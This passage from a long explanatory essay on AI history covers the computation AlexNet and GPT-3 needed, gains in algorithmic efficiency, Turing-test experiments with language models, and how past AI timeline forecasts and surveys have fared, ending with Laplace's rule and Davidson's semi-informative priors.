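The data came from the internet. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs gathered from the web and labelled by tens of thousands of people through an online marketplace for small jobs. Nobody could have assembled it so cheaply before digital cameras, search engines and online hiring.

The computing power came from chips built for video games. Graphics chips (GPUs) do thousands of simple sums at once to draw a scene, and a neural network also consists mostly of simple sums that don't depend on each other. In 2007 Nvidia made its chips easier to program for other purposes, and by 2011 Schmidhuber's group was winning image-recognition contests with convolutional networks on GPUs.

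In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers and about 60 million weights. It learned from 1.2 million photographs. Its cells passed positive signals through at full strength, which reduced the fading problem. The contest allowed five guesses for each picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. Most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years.

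### How long would older machines have needed?

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated AlexNet's training in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). It took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second at most. (An operation is one addition or multiplication.) They assumed that the cards averaged a third of that speed:

2 cards × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 trillion × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

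That is 500 quadrillion, about half of them multiplications and half additions. The speeds of the other machines come from several places:

- For the Analytical Engine, Menabrea gave up to three minutes for a multiplication and Babbage one second for an addition, so a pair takes 181 seconds.
- A 1955 US Army survey of computers listed ENIAC at 2.8 thousandths of a second for a multiplication and 0.2 thousandths for an addition.
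- LeCun's workstation was a Sun-4/260. His network did 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every image it saw. Training showed it 167,693 images and tripled the work to include the pass backwards, which comes to 64 billion operations in three days.
- IBM gave its RS/6000 Model 320 workstation of 1990 a speed of 7.4 million operations a second on Linpack, a standard test.
- ASCI Red, an American supercomputer built to simulate nuclear weapons, headed the TOP500 list in June 1997 with 1.07 trillion operations a second on the same test.
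- Nvidia gives its H100 chip a maximum of 989 trillion operations a second for this kind of work, and the calculation again assumes a third of that.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine (1840 design) | 0.011 | 1.4 trillion years |
| ENIAC (1945) | 670 | 24 million years |
| LeCun's Sun workstation (1989) | 248,000 | 64,000 years |
| IBM RS/6000 (1990) | 7.4 million | 2,100 years |
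| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.07 trillion | 5.4 days |
| Two GTX 580 cards (2012) | 1.04 trillion | 5.5 days |
| One H100 (2022) | 330 trillion | 25 minutes |

The Analytical Engine's time is about a hundred times the age of the universe. This estimate is high because it uses Menabrea's figure for twenty-digit numbers, and a network needs only a few digits. Even at one operation a second, though, the job would take 16 billion years. The comparison also ignores memory, which would have stopped the older machines long before speed did. AlexNet has 60 million weights, while Babbage planned room for a thousand numbers.

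From ENIAC to the H100, computing speed doubled about every two years for 77 years. The ASCI Red row matters most for explaining the delay, because it shows that a government could have trained AlexNet fifteen years earlier. It would have needed the training images, a program that could keep thousands of processors busy, and a reason to lend a weapons computer to a field that most experts had given up on. By 2012, two graduate students could do it on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards without needing anyone's permission.

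### From pictures to language

AI for language needed one more change. An LSTM must process a sentence one word at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle, and it tends to lose information about words it processed much earlier.

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a network that directly compares every word in a passage with every other word. To interpret "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the network must determine what "it" refers to. It scores the other words for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, perhaps 0.7 for "trophy", 0.2 for "case" and 0.1 for the rest combined. It then mixes information from those words into its representation of "it" in those proportions. Training sets the weights that produce the scores. The network can do all these comparisons at once, so it makes good use of the chips' capacity.

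Researchers then found that a transformer trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text picked up grammar, facts and some reasoning. This training needed no human labels, so any text on the web could serve as training material. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned from 300 billion words and pieces of words. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English that researchers used from the 1960s onwards, had one million words.

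In the eight years between AlexNet and GPT-3, investment did more than better chips to increase the amount of computation used in training. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about 630,000 times as many as AlexNet. OpenAI's Nvidia V100 chips were only about 80 times as fast as AlexNet's GTX 580s. The remaining factor of nearly 8,000 came from using more chips for longer, which mostly meant spending more money. AlexNet had persuaded companies that the spending was worthwhile.

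GPT-3 continued text but was not very good at following instructions. In early 2022 OpenAI described training versions of the model on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of answers. Testers preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same approach, and its release set off a much larger spending boom. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

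### A 1989 network with 33 years of hindsight

If a lack of ideas held AI back, modern ideas should greatly improve an old network without a bigger computer. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested this by rebuilding LeCun's zip-code network and training it on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he used handwritten digits from a larger collection called MNIST, scaled down to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds, compared with three days for the original network. He then added later inventions one after another and counted the network's mistakes on 2,007 test digits.

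| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring errors | 87 |
| Modern way of adjusting weights as well | 72 |
| Slightly shifted copies of the training images as well | 43 |
| Dropout and simpler cells as well | 32 |
| 1989 design with seven times as many images | 54 |
| All the modern ideas and the extra images | 24 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen cells during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them. The ideas in the table removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes, but they needed almost four times as much training, which in 1989 would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. Many of the other famous inventions since 1989 help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that a time traveller would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer.

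This is good evidence that ideas alone would not have turned a 1989 machine into anything like ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about how much ideas matter in general, because reading digits was already nearly solved, which left little room for improvement. Karpathy also knew which ideas to try. Researchers in 1989 would have had to find them among many that didn't work, and each attempt would have taken three days or more.

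### How much computing do better ideas save?

New ideas help more in larger networks. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, through changes such as shortcuts between layers and better choices of network size.

Estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then separated the effect of computing power from the effect of better methods with a simple equation:

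capability = k × log(training operations) + b

The number k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave a k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain through computation alone, a developer would have to multiply the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. Better methods therefore cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

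The leading models improved by 0.55 points a year in total, so by this estimate methods contributed slightly more than half. The estimate is very uncertain, because different families of Meta's models give different values of k, and the yearly saving could be anywhere from zero to fiftyfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives two reasons to doubt that a stream of new algorithms explains these savings. Much of the improvement may come from better training data, including text written by larger models. Some ideas also save more as models grow. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, one design saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

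The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an extrapolation to runs of the size used in 2017, which gives a saving of about 91 times. The IBM workstation of 1990 would have needed more than four years for the smallest of these runs, so anyone who had thought of the transformer then would have had trouble finding out how good it was.

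Recent evidence from AI companies favours ideas more strongly. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that much of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese news site IT之家. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by his colleague Jared Kaplan (2026), compares models' scores on a capability index with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text before any further training. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour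 that led to good results. Turing tried a distantly related method on paper in 1948, using pleasure and pain signals.

Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, so two models with equal losses may have taken different amounts of it to train. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had assumed. But 10²⁶ is still 200 million times as many as AlexNet took. Ideas can lead progress among models of that size, but that doesn't mean they could have done so in 1990.

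Finding the ideas also takes computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computers to run their experiments cannot learn which ideas work. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, so doubling the computation for experiments speeds up progress by 37 per cent with the same staff. The exponents are rough guesses about present-day laboratories, but the point applies even more to LeCun's generation, who waited days to test a tiny network.

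### Could working AI have come earlier?

One argument that working AI could have come earlier is that good ideas went unused for years. Backpropagation took sixteen years to gain wide attention, and the LSTM and convolutional networks were out of fashion for much of the 1990s and 2000s. The supercomputer ASCI Red could have trained AlexNet in 1997. The fastest computer of June 2013, China's Tianhe-2, did 33.9 quadrillion operations a second on the Linpack test, so it could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about three and a half months, seven years before OpenAI did. But the transformer had not yet been invented, and nobody was willing to use the machine that way.

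Modern methods seem to move the date even earlier. ASCI Red could perform 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in a year, and training GPT-3 took about 9,300 times as many. If methods improve sixfold a year, slightly more than five years of progress would make up the difference. In theory, someone who took the methods of 2026 back to 1997 could have trained a model as good as GPT-3 in a year on ASCI Red.

I would not put much weight on that last calculation, and neither should a forecaster.

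The sixfold figure comes from models far larger than any ASCI Red could have trained, and the transformer's advantage shrinks in small training runs. Some of the saving also comes from training on text written by bigger models, which did not exist in 1997. Epoch AI derives a rate of progress of 2.23 times a year from the experiments on transformers and LSTMs. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than eleven years.

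The main argument against an earlier date for working AI is that researchers could not skip the intermediate steps. They discovered the value of large networks by training slightly larger ones and seeing them improve, and each step had to be cheap enough for someone to try without knowing the result. Governments had money for big AI projects in the 1980s, but they spent it on expert systems, which had far better results at the time.

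Hardware seems to have set the earliest possible date for working AI, while ideas, data and money determined how much later it arrived. With luck and a generous sponsor, image recognition might have arrived up to fifteen years sooner and language models perhaps seven. Neither was possible in the 1970s. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, had a top speed of 160 million operations a second and would have needed about a century to train AlexNet. The first AI winter therefore probably delayed the field only a little.

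## How accurate were the forecasts made along the way?

Several of the best-known AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought machines would match people within about twenty years. Some people at the time expected a long wait, and since 2016 AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected. The failed early forecasts, which people often cite as a reason to doubt new ones, are therefore only part of the record.

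Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. Most of the wording of the 1957 to 1970 forecasts below comes from his quotations.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | A machine wins at least 30% of five-minute imitation games | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
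| 1952 | Alan Turing | A machine has a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Probably too pessimistic |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines "may" surpass us within our lifetime | 2016, when Minsky died | Had not happened, but "may" protects him |
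| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1963 | Claude Shannon | Nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two | 1973 to 1983 | Correct |
| 1965 | Hubert Dreyfus | Various abilities are impossible for a "digital computer" | No date | Wrong as written, mostly right as meant |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Missed |
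| 1970 | I. J. Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| 1973 | James Lighthill | The general-purpose robot is a mirage | No date | Right for decades |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Supercomputers match the human brain | 2010 | Speed on time, intelligence not |
| 2001 | Ray Kurzweil | $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2023 | Short by roughly a hundredfold |
| 2002 | Ray Kurzweil | A machine passes a long Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
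| 2011 | Shane Legg | Even chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Not yet due |

Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, is the forecaster people quote most. Many sources date his line about "any work" to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but he wrote it in 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But this softens only Simon's forecast about jobs, not his forecast about what machines could do, because comparative advantage can keep people in work even when machines are better at everything.

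Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, was unusual in giving a range. In 1959 he guessed that the machine was "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" away, provided it arrived within a century at all, which he thought likely. His central date was 1979 in that forecast, 1978 in his 1962 forecast and 1994 by 1970, so his estimate of the time remaining rose from 20 years to 24 over eleven years.

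Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, then extended the trend in computer speed to find when computers would reach it. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists the date he forecast in 1988 as 2010. Supercomputers passed his figure for the brain, 10 trillion operations a second, by 2002, but no program could use that speed to think like a person. Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts in a similar way, put the brain at 20 quadrillion operations a second. In 2023, $1,000 spent on a graphics card bought 100 to 200 trillion operations a second.

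Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on his forecast for 2029. The rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, so shorter tests can't settle the bet.

The pessimists are harder to score because they rarely gave dates. In his report, the philosopher Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Taken literally, those claims were wrong, and in 1967 he lost a game to a chess program after mocking earlier ones. But Muehlhauser points out that elsewhere in the report, Dreyfus makes clear that he means a computer programmed with the rule-based methods of the time. Muehlhauser finds that, read that way, Dreyfus's criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

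Lighthill doubted the scientists who wrote to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he was right. He also expected AI to split into automation and the study of the brain, with little of value connecting the two. That forecast now looks wrong, because the networks behind ChatGPT, which are used for office work, developed from models of nerve cells.

### Turing's two dates

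In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. For the forecast to come true, a machine had to fool interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time. Turing meant this as a forecast of what programmers would achieve by then, not as the pass mark for the imitation game.

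Turing thought a billion binary digits of storage would be necessary, which is 125 megabytes. A good home computer in 2000 had 128 megabytes of memory, so the hardware was available on time, but nobody knew how to write the program.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports the best test of the rest of his forecast. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The main results come from 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of fifteen minutes with another 205 online workers.

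Some of the language models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the person.

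| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. The result was also well above the 30 per cent Turing had predicted, but it took about seventy-five years rather than the fifty he expected.

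A machine might have met Turing's threshold slightly sooner. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an online test in which GPT-4, with its best instructions, was judged human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports 54 and 67 per cent in a more controlled version. But interrogators in these tests talked to only one witness at a time and could call every witness human, so the percentages are hard to compare with Turing's.

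Thirty per cent is also a low bar. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 five-minute games with online workers, and two more wins would have put it above Turing's threshold. Some interrogators chose it as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. Nobody in 1966 would have had that expectation, so a program's score depends partly on when the test takes place. GPT-4.5's lead over ELIZA is too large for this effect to explain.

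The test measures something narrower than Turing had in mind. He imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They mostly made small talk and judged the style of the answers. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

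Turing was much more cautious in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, where he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* uses this remark to dismiss as a myth the idea that he expected a machine to pass around 2000. The remark is compatible with his earlier forecast, because a machine can win 30 per cent of short games long before it can withstand unrestricted questioning.

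The interrogators in the fifteen-minute games could ask anything, but they did no better than chance against GPT-5. By that evidence, the date Turing gave in 1952 was at least 26 years too late. A panel of experts with several hours might do better. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, and experts would know to try both.

### How common was the early optimism?

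Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people exaggerate how extreme it was. The worst example of exaggeration is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Turing "Ronald" and said a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The table above omits the quotation because of these problems.

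Doubters were easy to find. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's view of computers was almost completely false. Pierce said he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer from 1954, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

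We can roughly check Minsky's bet. The 704 did about 12,000 additions a second. LeCun's 1989 network needed 128,000 operations to read one handwritten digit, which would have taken the 704 more than ten seconds. Printed letters are easier to read than handwriting, so Minsky might still have won with a simpler program, but his broader claim that programming was all the machine lacked was probably wrong.

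Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, spoke at the same event. He said that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single part had a simple job and "this group of components together performs such and such function". That is a good description of a modern neural network, though engineers ended up simulating such networks on ordinary chips. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, because computers had a few thousand simulated nerve cells at best and nobody knew how to connect more.

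Most early AI papers gave no forecast. Optimists had more reason to publish a date than people who thought the question premature, so the surviving predictions probably make the field look more confident than it was. The first survey of experts, in 1972, supports this. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. When the 50 years ended in 2022, working AI had arrived but had not reached the adult human level described in the survey. The majority who expected it within 50 years were therefore too optimistic, but only about a quarter of respondents had a timetable anything like Simon's.

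By then the founders' optimism had embarrassed people, and later forecasts became rarer and vaguer. The collection of predictions Muehlhauser studied has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. In 1977 McCarthy said human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years, a range too wide to test in a lifetime. Investors became excited about expert systems in the 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks their interest was mostly in commercial products. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn each other about overselling.

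Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, he might have believed Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't be sure, since he already knew what happened.

### A database of 95 dates

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried a more systematic approach in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their data came from two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI, who searched the literature and found 257 predictions made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 were about when AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala converted each of the 95 into a single date and compared the dates.

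The experts disagreed widely, and as a group their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The data did not support the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the data on the forum LessWrong, found that 15 to 25 years fitted better than the 20 or 30 years in another joke, that AI is always that far away.

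Reducing a forecast to one date loses a lot of information. Good's 1959 forecast, which gave a 17-year range, becomes 1979, and a survey of dozens of people becomes the median answer. The data also had errors. Its compilers had often relied on secondary sources, and Muehlhauser frequently found discrepancies when he checked the originals.

He sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (The group sizes he lists add up to 75, so one of them is probably a misprint.) Forecasts from people who regularly talk to each other are not independent, and a compiler with different friends might have produced quite a different collection.

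The research group AI Impacts, which later worked with the same collection, concludes in its *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* that forecasts look fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of very early ones that were somewhat optimistic. That makes it hard to argue that the whole field spent decades promising AI too soon. But forecasts that always put AI about 20 years away are not much use, because they do not respond to what has happened since the earlier ones were made.

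### How survey answers moved

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers choose whom to ask and ask everyone the same question. The table shows the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, according to either the typical respondent or the combined forecast of all respondents.

| Survey | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Conference in Oxford, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
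| Four groups of experts, 2012–13 | 2040 | About 27 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The last three surveys are the best ones to compare because they used much the same question. *Timeline of AI timelines* describes the 2022 answer as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one, meaning that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. It then moved another twelve years earlier in little more than a year. The main reason is probably the release of ChatGPT, which came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

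The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the 2047 figure came from asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two events should come at nearly the same time. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had not thought the matter through, so neither date can be treated as a precise estimate.

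Surveys have been more useful for near-term questions, though the experts were sometimes too cautious. In 2016 the respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. Another 2016 poll was more accurate. None of the eighty fellows of a leading AI society who responded expected superintelligence (intellect beyond people's in practically every field) within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026.

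### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the most detailed forecast of the period in 2020. It compared how much computation developers would be able to use with how much they would need to train a transformative AI, one that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much they would need, so Cotra made several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computation a human brain does, and another from the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history. She then weighted and combined the anchors.

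Available computation grows because developers buy more computing power each year and better algorithms get more out of it. Multiplying the two gives effective computation. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, using John Crox's comparison of its assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 per cent. Effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, instead of the 3.6 implied by her assumptions.

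A simplified version shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to the target as about twelve powers of ten. If effective computation grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

With g at 3.6, the wait is about 22 years, which gives 2042. Correcting only the rate for algorithms raises g to 8.3 and cuts the wait to 13 years. Correcting everything else as well raises g to 10.7 but shortens the wait by only one more year. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because growth slows over time in her model.

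Cotra warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithms. She relied mainly on one paper, the study of AlexNet's efficiency, which found an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered that figure because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow test than on a broad one. Her adjustment was in the wrong direction, because new methods turned out to improve efficiency more in big language models than in small image networks.

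Some readers of the review suspected that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have changed something else to keep the final date respectable. Alexander doubts it, since the study she used was the only one of its kind available. His point is fair for that one number, but she could choose many others in the model. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on his blog, gives an example from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provided almost no information about AI in 2020.

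Alexander judged Cotra's forecast of the 2050s against what forecasters believed in 2026, when AGI had not yet arrived. We can already say that her assumption about algorithms was wrong, but we can't yet say the same of her date. The forecast's narrow range is easier to criticise, because she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research had pointed out that Cotra used single values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress, which made the model overconfident.

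### What the mistakes have in common

Forecasters have done better with hardware than with software. Turing was right about memory, Moravec about supercomputers, and Cotra about spending and prices, although Kurzweil expected cheap computing too soon. People have measured hardware for decades, but for most of this history they had no similar measurements for programs, so forecasters guessed. Simon and Minsky expected good programs to come quickly, and Cotra expected algorithms to improve slowly.

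Another mistake was to treat one ability as a sign of all the others. Many early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. *Fortune* magazine described the same error in 1982 as the "first-step fallacy", which means seeing one simple program work and assuming that an intelligent machine will follow. Anyone who treats a high score on one current test as proof that AGI is close may be making the same mistake.

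### Do the false alarms discredit new forecasts?

One reason to doubt experts' AI forecasts today is that Simon and Minsky, who had built some of the first AI programs and knew the field as well as anyone, got theirs wrong. If expertise didn't prevent errors in 1960, a forecaster today needs a reason to think it would now.

But a long run of failed forecasts is weaker evidence about the date of AGI than it seems. Suppose a forecaster has announced every year since 1956 that AGI will arrive within 20 years. If it arrives in 2035, the 59 forecasts from 1956 to 2014 are wrong and every later one is right. If it arrives in 2135, those 59 are wrong too, so the record up to 2014 is the same in both cases. That record is a good reason to ignore this forecaster, whose announcements never change, but not a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

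The reasons the early forecasts failed are more useful to study. Shannon and Dreyfus named specific things that the machines of the 1960s could not do, such as recognising patterns and coping with the meaning of language. Those objections were strong then, but computers can now do both, so a sceptic today needs new ones. One is that AI is unreliable in long or unfamiliar work.

The errors have also changed direction. The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were too early, while the 2016 survey expected AI to write essays later than it did, and Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Judging by everything measured since, a reader in 2020 who added ten years to Cotra's date to allow for the field's history of hype would have made the forecast worse.

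## How much does the choice of start date change a forecast?

Failed attempts to build AGI are better evidence than failed predictions of it, because each year of trying without success makes the task look a little harder. How much harder depends on how many years we count. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI since the Dartmouth workshop, and 183 since Babbage's paper on the Analytical Engine.

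Davidson (2021), in the Open Philanthropy report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, showed how to turn a count like that into a probability. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and hears every year how much work and computing power has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. He asked how likely this person should think it is, at the end of 2020, that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

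### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson started from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a different question. Suppose we know nothing about the universe except that the Sun has risen every day so far. What is the chance that it will rise tomorrow? The share of past days on which it rose is 100 per cent, but three sunrises in a row would hardly justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that the Sun had some fixed chance of rising each day, and that at the start every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, was equally likely. Each sunrise then makes the higher values more likely. The result is a simple formula:

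chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5. The formula works as if we had observed one success and one failure before the first day. Davidson calls these virtual observations.

To apply the rule to AGI, we treat every year since 1956 as a trial. After 64 failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. For a longer period, we multiply the yearly chances of failure, so the chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or 80 per cent. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

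This figure is too high because Laplace's rule starts with absurdly high odds. In 1956, before any failures, it would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and 91 per cent within ten. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary, because the rule gives the first trial an even chance however short it is. The chance of success within the first ten years falls to 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99 per cent if each lasts a month.

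Laplace's rule is also behind the idea that whatever has gone on for some time will probably go on for about as long again. After 183 years without AGI since Babbage's paper, the rule gives an even chance of AGI within the next 184 years, or by 2204. Davidson distrusts this kind of reasoning. By the same logic, a building that has stood for a month has an even chance of coming down within the next month, though anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to last for decades.

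### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's trials but made four of the assumptions adjustable:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year of effort, before anyone has failed. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson's best guess is 1/300, and he prefers values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based largely on how long other ambitious research has taken.
- The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses 1, and Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1.
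- The start date is the year from which failures count. Failures before then should be very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt. It can be a year, or a fixed percentage of growth in research or computing power.

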